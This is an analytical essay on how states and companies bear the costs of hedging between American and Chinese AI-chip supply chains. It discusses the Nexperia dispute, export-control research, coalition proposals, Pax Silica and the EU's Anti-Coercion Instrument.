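The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company, which included Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a Cold War-era law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, saying he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder,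 and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. European factories made many of the company's wafers and sent them to China to be cut into chips and packaged. The Chinese operations had accounted for about half of Nexperia's production volume, according to CBT News' *Wingtech warns Nexperia dispute threatens global chip supply*. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them.

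The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico, and in November it told investors the shortage would cut its operating profit for the year by 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). Carmakers eventually found ways around the shortage, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October. Washington then suspended its ownership rule for a year, and Beijing began to allow exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. By then, Nexperia's Chinese unit had vowed to operate independently (Feng and Perez, *A timeline of the Sino-Dutch row over the control of chipmaker Nexperia*).

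Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026) reported that the court kept its measures in force and ordered a formal investigation in February 2026. Nexperia accused the managers of its Chinese units of refusing wafers, withholding payments and opening unauthorised bank accounts. In March the Chinese unit announced that it had made small batches of chips on 12-inch wafers. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* described the unit as building a supply chain separate from the Dutch company.

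The two halves were still in court in late 2026. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had created a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejected the claims, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Later that month the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and its appointed officials began to look for investors. The officials denied planning to divide the company, though Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that Wingtech's shares had fallen by more than 70 per cent since January, though Nexperia may not account for the whole fall.

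A state that refuses a few export licences probably risks less than this dispute suggests, since taking control of a company is much more provocative. The dispute also shows that a product's price is a poor guide to the damage from losing it. The Netherlands kept control of the Dutch company but not of the Chinese plants, and Honda, which was not a party to the dispute, lost about $1 billion.

### Chinese penalties for following foreign rules

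A company that obeys one government's restrictions may break another's law. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone from carrying out or helping to carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those who suffer losses can sue in a Chinese court.

Wingtech's 2026 case against Nexperia shows how a Chinese company can use such a claim. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and other defendants for enforcing "discriminatory restrictive measures" that the Dutch side imposed. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets before any trial, a little over a quarter of the claim. It also froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Three individuals are among the defendants, according to Global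 Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), so managers may have to consider their own liability as well as the company's.

The threat of legal action in China is strongest against companies with property there. Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants in the country, and ASML has customers and service staff. An Emirati data centre operator with no Chinese assets has much less to fear from a Chinese court. If it uses both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, however, it may be caught between the American guidance on Ascend and Beijing's warning against enforcing that guidance. Legal advice can reduce this risk but cannot remove the conflict between the two governments' demands.

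### What companies say about export controls

Governments rarely publish the threats they make, but executives have to explain lost sales to investors. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to search for such explanations in about 364,000 transcripts of earnings calls from around the world, 220,000 from companies listed in mainland China, and 200,000 analyst reports. By March 2026 the sample had grown to 1,220,431 documents (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026).

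A language model first marks each document that discusses tariffs, sanctions, export controls or similar policies. It then answers about 55 questions on each marked document, including who imposed the policy, whom it targeted and how the company responded. The model should record a response only if the text attributes it to the policy. For example, it should not count a new factory if the company mentions the factory and tariffs in the same call without connecting them.

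Western companies largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, according to Clayton and colleagues. The model marked 25 of ASML's calls between January 2021 and January 2025 as discussing export controls, with lower sales in China as the main effect. Yet ASML's revenue from China rose sharply in 2023, as customers bought machines before the controls tightened. "Lower sales" in this data can therefore mean losing sales of particular products while total sales grow. Nvidia also complied, but told investors in November 2022 that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost sales.

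Chinese companies often responded with more research. In the March 2026 version, which had 1,937 observations, being in the targeted country made a Chinese company about 33 percentage points more likely to report increasing its research spending because of export controls. The corresponding figure for companies elsewhere was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pflueger (2026), in *Discussion*, reported a newer version with 4,573 observations, in which the figures were 37 points for Chinese companies and 18 for companies elsewhere. The response of Chinese companies therefore no longer looks so different from that of other targets.

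*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) sorts the reasons Chinese companies give for this research. Some want to build the technology they can no longer buy, some want to redesign their products to avoid it, and others see a chance to sell to Chinese customers who now prefer domestic suppliers. Research to replace the technology or win those customers could shrink a seller state's market even after it lifts its controls.

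These results depend on what companies choose to say. Clayton and colleagues checked their method against 100 Chinese companies on American export control lists, and the model identified only 25 per cent as reporting that export controls affected them. That was nearly four times the rate for unlisted Chinese companies, so the measure detects real pressure but evidently misses much of it. A statement that research spending will rise also doesn't show how much a company spent or whether the work succeeded, and Chinese executives may have political reasons to announce such plans. The researchers found broadly similar patterns in analyst reports, which is somewhat reassuring, though analysts get much of their information from the same executives.

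### Lost sales and investment

A seller state hedges by continuing to sell to China, and it loses sales when it stops. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly trade before and after unilateral American measures. American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. A country that stays out of American controls can therefore gain business in the short run, which helps explain why American companies want allied countries to join.

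Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that the average American supplier affected by export restrictions lost $857 million in market value, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions have real costs for U.S. companies, report finds*. Together the suppliers lost $130 billion, which implies that there were about 150 of them. Lawfare puts the total at more than $150 billion. Both totals reflect investors' expectations of earnings over many years, so they are not comparable with one year's lost sales. The suppliers' Chinese customers bought more from Chinese companies and from firms in countries allied with the United States, whose revenues rose.

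Losses from export controls can spread beyond the controlled goods. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) found that American exporters affected by the 2014 restrictions on Russia also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. A VoxEU study of Huawei's Japanese suppliers found that research-intensive suppliers were still exporting less to China in 2021, while suppliers of simpler parts had recovered. One likely reason is that customised parts are harder to sell to other buyers. On that evidence, makers of specialised chip equipment would be among the slowest to recover from a ban.

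A buyer state that hedges may lose investment. If G42 had kept its Chinese hardware, it might not have received Microsoft's $1.5 billion, which could easily be worth more than a few thousand Ascend chips.

### A model of fragmentation

If many states build separate systems to protect themselves, each system may become more expensive for everyone, as the theory of fragmentation predicts. Toledo and Montes-Rojas estimate the losses when political tension obstructs investment in AI. Their model has two large economies, one advanced in AI and one lagging behind. Owning foreign assets becomes more expensive as the political distance between the two, measured from 0 to 1, increases. This discourages cross-border investment and raises the price of imported AI equipment. Companies can borrow only a fixed share of the value of their capital, so a shortage of funds can also lead them to hire fewer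 workers.

The loss at a distance of 0.3, which the two economists consider close to the present level, is equivalent to giving up 0.42 to 1.02 per cent of consumption for life. The range depends mainly on how easily AI can replace workers. Losses are about five times as large at a distance of 0.9. The economy behind in AI loses at least four times as much as the leading one, which gains slightly in one scenario. Within a country, the poorest fifth of households lose 1.25 per cent and the richest fifth 0.5 per cent.

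In the model, a *connector* economy, politically closer to each rival than they are to each other, gains 0.35 to 0.72 per cent of lifetime consumption by passing investment between them. The gain disappears when the political distance between the rivals is 0.9. Hedging is therefore most beneficial when relations between the great powers are bad enough to make an intermediary useful but good enough for both to tolerate one.

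These figures are scenarios, not forecasts. The most extreme one is especially doubtful because the published numbers are inconsistent. The cost of holding foreign assets rises 3.7 times, from about 0.013 at a distance of 0.3 to about 0.048 at 0.9. But the paper's formula adds a fixed cost to one that is proportional to distance, so tripling the distance should at most triple the total. The model also only makes foreign investment more expensive, whereas an export ban can stop a sale entirely. A connector in the model doesn't pay for duplicate engineers or suffer retaliation, so its estimated gain is probably too large.

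### The cost of relying on one power

A state that does not hedge avoids these costs but depends on decisions made elsewhere. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as inconsistent. The Trump administration relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress tried to tighten them. The think tank advises middle powers to be cautious about relying on AI systems they do not control and to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states. Malaysia's experience supports the warning. The country dropped its Huawei project in 2025 but still came under an American licence requirement in 2026.

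*Geoeconomics* (Maggiori, 2026) compares what countries would lose if the United States and its allies, or China and its partners, cut them off completely. The chart for the American coalition runs to losses of 25 per cent, and the one for the Chinese coalition to 10 per cent. Singapore and Vietnam are among the most exposed in both, so siding with either power would leave them vulnerable to the other. These losses cover all goods and services, including finance, and are far larger than those a ban on accelerators alone could cause.

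Whether a hedge is worth its price depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a second system costs an extra $100 million a year and would halve the damage from losing American supply, from $1 billion to $500 million. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the state's expected cost is $250 million a year without the second system and $225 million with it, including the extra $100 million. But buying from Huawei may anger Washington and make a cut-off more likely. If it raised the chance to 35 per cent, the expected cost with the second system would be $275 million a year, more than the $250 million without it.

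This favours hedges that neither power has much reason to punish. Such a hedge is hard to find for accelerators, because the main alternative outside American control is also the most likely to provoke a response.

### Who pays

| Source of the cost | Companies | The state making the choice | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hardware systems | Extra engineers and testing | Subsidies for public systems | Little direct effect |
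| Removing a supplier | Discarded equipment and staff time | Compensation, $4.98 billion in the American programme | Phone users waiting for 5G |
| Retaliation | Frozen assets and divided operations | Pressure to reverse its decision | Carmakers short of chips |
| Giving up sales to China | Lower revenue and market value | Less tax and employment | More business for rival suppliers |
| Fragmentation | More expensive capital | Gains as a connector, or losses if relations worsen | Largest losses in countries behind in AI |
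| Relying on one power | Projects delayed by licensing | A weaker position in the next negotiation | More influence for the dominant power |

The government gets most of the bargaining benefit from a hedge, but companies pay much of the cost. An operator that must maintain a Huawei system for the sake of its country's independence will want compensation, and the American carriers' experience gives it reason to ask for the money in advance. If the government refuses, the operator may let the system become outdated, and foreign negotiators will stop treating it as a real alternative.

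Governments have less reason to consider the costs they impose abroad than at home. Neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government had to compensate Honda for its lost production. A carmaker can protect itself by approving a second supplier for each simple chip, which would take business from both halves of Nexperia even if their dispute ended.

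## Proposals for states to bargain together

Several policy institutes have proposed that secondary states share the cost of alternatives to American and Chinese technology, or bargain as a group. No such group seems to have negotiated with Washington or Beijing over AI chips yet, so the proposals are largely untested. They are based mostly on what each country could contribute and on the precedent of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with American companies.

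### Why a joint threat is hard to sustain

Suppose three states sell similar machines to a great power, and all three want it to relax an export rule. Each state that stops selling loses 6 in revenue but persuades the great power to relax the rule a little, which is worth 3 to each of the three states, including any that keep selling.

| Other states withholding | Result for a state that withholds | Result for a state that sells |
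|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 6 |

Each of the three states gains 3 if they all withhold. But each gains more by selling, whatever the others do, so without an enforceable agreement all three sell and gain nothing. Immersion scanners come close to this case because ASML and Nikon both make them. If only the Netherlands stopped selling, Nikon could take some of ASML's customers, which would make selling even more attractive to Japan.

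The group could fine any member that sells. With a fine of 4, a state that sold while the others withheld would get 2 instead of 6, so it would do better to withhold and get 3. But the great power could then break up the group by offering one member slightly more than 1.

Repetition can also discourage defection. If the same dispute came up every year and one defection ended cooperation for good, a defector would get 6 once, while a loyal member would get 3 every year. Staying loyal is worthwhile if states value next year's gain at least half as much as this year's. However, customers who have been cut off once will look for other suppliers, so the group may not be able to use its threat again.

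When states control different chokepoints, a coalition would mainly have to protect any member that the United States punished. Accelerators need Dutch scanners, Korean memory and Taiwanese fabrication, so any one of these states could do great harm alone, and partners would add little to that harm. But each lacks the ability to withstand retaliation, the third of Rogers's three conditions for leverage.

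### Chatham House's four paths

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four ways for a country to gain more control over AI: specialize, align, share or hedge. Only sharing requires a group, and the other three are alternatives to joining one.

A state that specializes tries to become indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain. Chatham House gives ASML and TSMC as examples, and advises governments to block foreign takeovers of such companies and to trade their products for guaranteed long-term access to AI models or compute. It considers Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom. But it does not examine what the Netherlands has obtained by hosting ASML, and the export talks of 2022 to 2024 suggest that hosting an indispensable company does not by itself give a state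 enough leverage.

An aligned state commits itself to one superpower in return for better access. Chatham House's example is the UAE, which it thinks used its money and energy to win substantial concessions. Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and recommends written guarantees and an exit plan. Five months after the paper came out, Washington lifted the limit on G42's chip imports but also told the company to become American or apply again, which is equally consistent with the better access alignment is meant to bring and the risk Chatham House described.

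A hedging state combines technology from several countries. Chatham House's example is Japan, which uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services alongside Japanese telecoms companies and language models. This protects Japan if one company fails or raises prices, but Japan's advanced computing still depends on decisions by the US government.

States that share would pool money for data centres and research staff, and set common rules for public purchasing, to negotiate together with the two superpowers and with AI companies. Chatham House thinks this works best when members face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. It suggests that small groups, such as the Gulf states with their cheap energy or the Nordic countries with their cool climates, would coordinate more easily than the EU. These conditions are sensible, but the paper does not explain how a group would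 punish a member that made a separate deal. It also claims that collective action makes it harder to isolate one member, which is true only if the others accept some losses to defend it.

### Brookings on portability and joint purchasing

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more detailed proposal for a coalition that would start with Europe, Japan and South Korea. It cites an American export-control directive from June 2026 as a reason for concern. The directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

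The coalition's members would share large training runs, computing clusters, testing and some data, but each would keep control of its own applications. The coalition would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other places where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Brookings also wants members to be able to move their programs and data between providers (*portability*).

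Governments can keep their software portable between chips more cheaply if they pool the work, because much of it is the same for every user. If keeping programs ready for a second kind of chip requires a $6 million-a-year team, three governments that share the team equally pay $2 million each. Pooling is easier to sustain than a joint embargo because the saving does not depend on anyone carrying out a threat.

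Brookings expects most of the coalition's strength to come from public purchasing. Governments would promise to buy a fixed share of certain products from the coalition's companies and let each other's companies compete. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, and one per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the EU's July 2026 tender for AI "gigafactories". But much of this spending goes on things like roads and medicines, and Brookings does not estimate how much a coalition could redirect. It admits that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible public funds would provide tens of billions.

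Brookings proposes holding the group together by giving members access to shared computing, intellectual property and purchasing contracts in proportion to what they contribute. In the earlier example, if a state that kept selling received none of the group's gains, it would get 0 instead of 6 while the others withheld, so it would prefer to join them and get 3. It would still not want to go first, because it would lose 3 by withholding alone. Binding purchase contracts could solve this by committing several governments at once.

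The rule works only for benefits that the group can keep from outsiders. A coalition can deny time on its computers to countries that contribute nothing, but those countries would still benefit if it persuaded Washington to relax a general export restriction.

Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital, a product and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but no one responsible for delivering a product. The comparison supports its advice about how to organise a coalition, but is less useful for judging whether an AI coalition could survive American pressure. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants the coalition to build on, plans to use roughly 27,500 Nvidia accelerators, whereas Airbus did not need Washington's permission to buy any comparable input.

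Brookings acknowledges this exposure and suggests joint stockpiles of accelerators, support for Japanese and Korean chipmakers, and freely available AI models as a fallback. A stockpile would be expensive. If AI hardware loses 40 per cent of its value a year, as Toledo and Montes-Rojas assume, $1 billion of unused chips would lose $400 million in the first year.

Brookings wants its proposed coalition to have more bargaining power, but says that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their lithography machines and memory chips "as instruments of pressure". The coalition would gain power by needing less from Washington, so Washington could demand less of it. It would not try to make an American refusal do more harm to the United States.

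### Bennett School on differing levers

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes smaller groups of states built around what each member does best. The essay describes a research programme at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy and does not report results. Liu points out that countries have very different sources of leverage. Germany and South Korea, for example, purify about 69 per cent of the silicon that China uses, although China is the largest producer of raw silicon.

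The members would pool complementary technologies, and their need for each other would hold the group together. Liu calls this "balanced interdependence" and hopes it would deter coercion by either superpower. One example is the supply chain for chips that use light, in which a French company makes the base material, an Israeli company makes the wafers, and an American and a Swedish company make the lasers. Because one of the laser makers is American, however, Washington would have authority over part of the chain.

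Mutual dependence can also divide a coalition. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then supported domestic producers. Liu uses the dispute to show that economic coercion can backfire. But Japan and South Korea are two of the most likely members of any such coalition, and one has already used a chokepoint against the other. Liu does not explain how later governments of the two countries would come to trust each other.

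### Gulf money and European customers

*A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, describes cooperation between Gulf states and European AI companies that has already begun. Gulf states have money and computing capacity but need customers that the United States will accept. European AI companies need capacity and want alternatives to American cloud providers, and they raise fewer security concerns among US officials than Chinese customers would. Iranian attacks on data centres have given Gulf investors another reason to build them abroad.

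In June 2026 the Emirati fund MGX, the French AI company Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance announced plans to expand a group of data centres in France to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package in Germany, including about 1 gigawatt of data centres.

Commercial contracts would hold this partnership together, and each side would get something it needed even if the other never supported it diplomatically. That makes the partnership more likely to last than a political alliance but also limits what it can achieve. It would help Europeans bargain with American cloud companies over prices, but it would give neither side much protection from the US government, because Nvidia is part of the French project and the Gulf's capacity depends on American licences. If Washington restricted chip exports,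 it could disrupt both partners' supply at once.

### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a large group of states on the AI supply chain, Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. France had opposed joining. According to a Euronews report relayed in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, the French described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

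The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also promise to "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no quotas, common control list or voting procedure, and gives a member no way to challenge another's export rules.

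The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasted this promise of access with the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that Pax Silica had so far attached no licensing requirements to the promise. But members cannot easily enforce a promise without conditions.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration describes the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect, from manufacturing knowledge to ports, and proposes five working groups. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that it creates no binding system of export restrictions against China. The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the signatories, though the *Financial Times* expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign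 within days.

Membership might give states more influence if it led Washington to consult them before changing its rules, but the first signs are poor. Singapore, a founder, signed the San Francisco Declaration, and four days later the Bureau of Industry and Security added it to the countries whose imports of advanced chips need a licence. Japan was also a founder and the Netherlands joined in June, but the MATCH Act, which applies to both, remained in the American defence bill. Members may still have won smaller changes in private. Some also gain projects, such as a scheme to move AI hardware through ports faster, which will start in Panama, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

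Membership in Pax Silica could also take away a state's option of joining a rival body. China launched one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report, describes a draft American letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, was then the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

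Such a condition would do little harm to the Netherlands or Japan, because neither was planning to rely on Chinese AI. It would harm Kazakhstan more, since both powers want its minerals and it can now bargain with each. Brookings objects that the draft does not name China, so Washington could also apply it to an independent coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea. That reading may be too pessimistic for a leaked draft, but it fits the stated aim of Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said the United States must make American-led systems "the global default".

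### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Most coalition proposals don't settle how to defend a member under pressure. The EU has a law for this, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it adopted in 2023 after China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The law applies when a foreign country uses, or threatens to use, measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy.

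The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether the foreign country's actions are coercion. This requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one government cannot block the decision. If negotiations with the foreign country fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property.

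The MATCH Act seems to fit the definition, because it would press the Netherlands to change its export rules. The United States would answer that it is protecting its security. An examination that began when the bill became law would also normally end after the compliance deadline, because the EU would need about six months to establish coercion and the original bill gives allies 150 days to comply. The EU could start earlier because its own law covers threats, but the Dutch did not ask for that law to be used when they appealed to EU trade ministers in November 2026.

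The instrument would let Europe retaliate against the United States without ASML losing customers, for example by excluding American cloud companies from some public contracts. This would also hurt European authorities that rely on those companies, so the threat is more credible for new contracts than for existing services.

### Using ASML's machines against China or the United States

In October 2025 China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested that Europe could respond by limiting sales of ASML's DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. Chinese fabs had no good substitute for these machines, and Washington was unlikely to object. But the limits would have cost ASML heavily, since China accounted for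 €2.4 billion, or 42 per cent, of its revenue from new systems in the third quarter of 2025. China could also have retaliated quickly, as it did within a week of the Dutch government taking control of Nexperia.

The MATCH Act would weaken this option. If American law stopped ASML from selling and servicing machines in China, Europe could no longer threaten to end those sales and services itself, or offer to continue them in exchange for rare earths. The Dutch would lose leverage over Beijing as well as control of their own licences.

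Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future*, suggests using the machines against the United States, arguing that leverage would shift overnight if the Netherlands loosened its export controls on China or merely hinted that they were conditional. But Washington would regain jurisdiction over many of these sales if the Dutch dropped their controls, so China would gain much less than Ghori expects. A hint would be less risky, but American officials would have little reason to believe it.

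The two suggestions also conflict. Europe would press Beijing by threatening to sell China fewer machines, and press Washington by threatening to sell China more. A government that tried both would make each threat less believable.

### What governments notice, want and can withstand

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht doubts that most governments understand AI well enough to bargain over it. Leicht's main evidence is the AI Diffusion Rule, which Leicht says drew no meaningful public reaction from the countries it affected. The UAE was the exception because it knew it could offer money and energy, and it negotiated accordingly.

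This probably understates the reaction, since the Associated Press reported that other countries had complained about the rule. Dutch ministers have also campaigned publicly against the MATCH Act since Leicht wrote. But the argument explains how a state can bargain badly even with good alternatives. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a country, but its government thinks they are worth 50. It will refuse to pay 60 and may think it is bargaining hard, although it has given up a gain of 40. Leicht therefore thinks Washington would benefit from better-informed partners, because they would concede more for access.

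Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move" for a Europe that had fallen behind in AI. In that position, Europe might impose the controls even if they did it great harm, so the threat could become more credible as Europe's other options got worse.

Even well-informed governments want different things. Brookings reports that EU members compete over which country will host computing centres, whose companies will lead and who will pay. Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer. Mistral, the company most often named as Europe's alternative to American AI, increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, so it would have reason to oppose a quarrel with the United States.

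The United States can also respond outside the chip trade. Brookings expects it might put conditions on GPU licences or cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining an independent coalition. A coalition could insure its members against some of the losses. If one country lost 30 units to retaliation and ten members shared the loss equally, each would pay 3. If Washington punished all ten the same way, each would lose 30 and the insurance would be useless, although this would also cost the United States much more.

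Insurance works only for losses that money can cover. The other members could compensate Taiwan or South Korea for a tariff, but they could not replace American weapons or troops.
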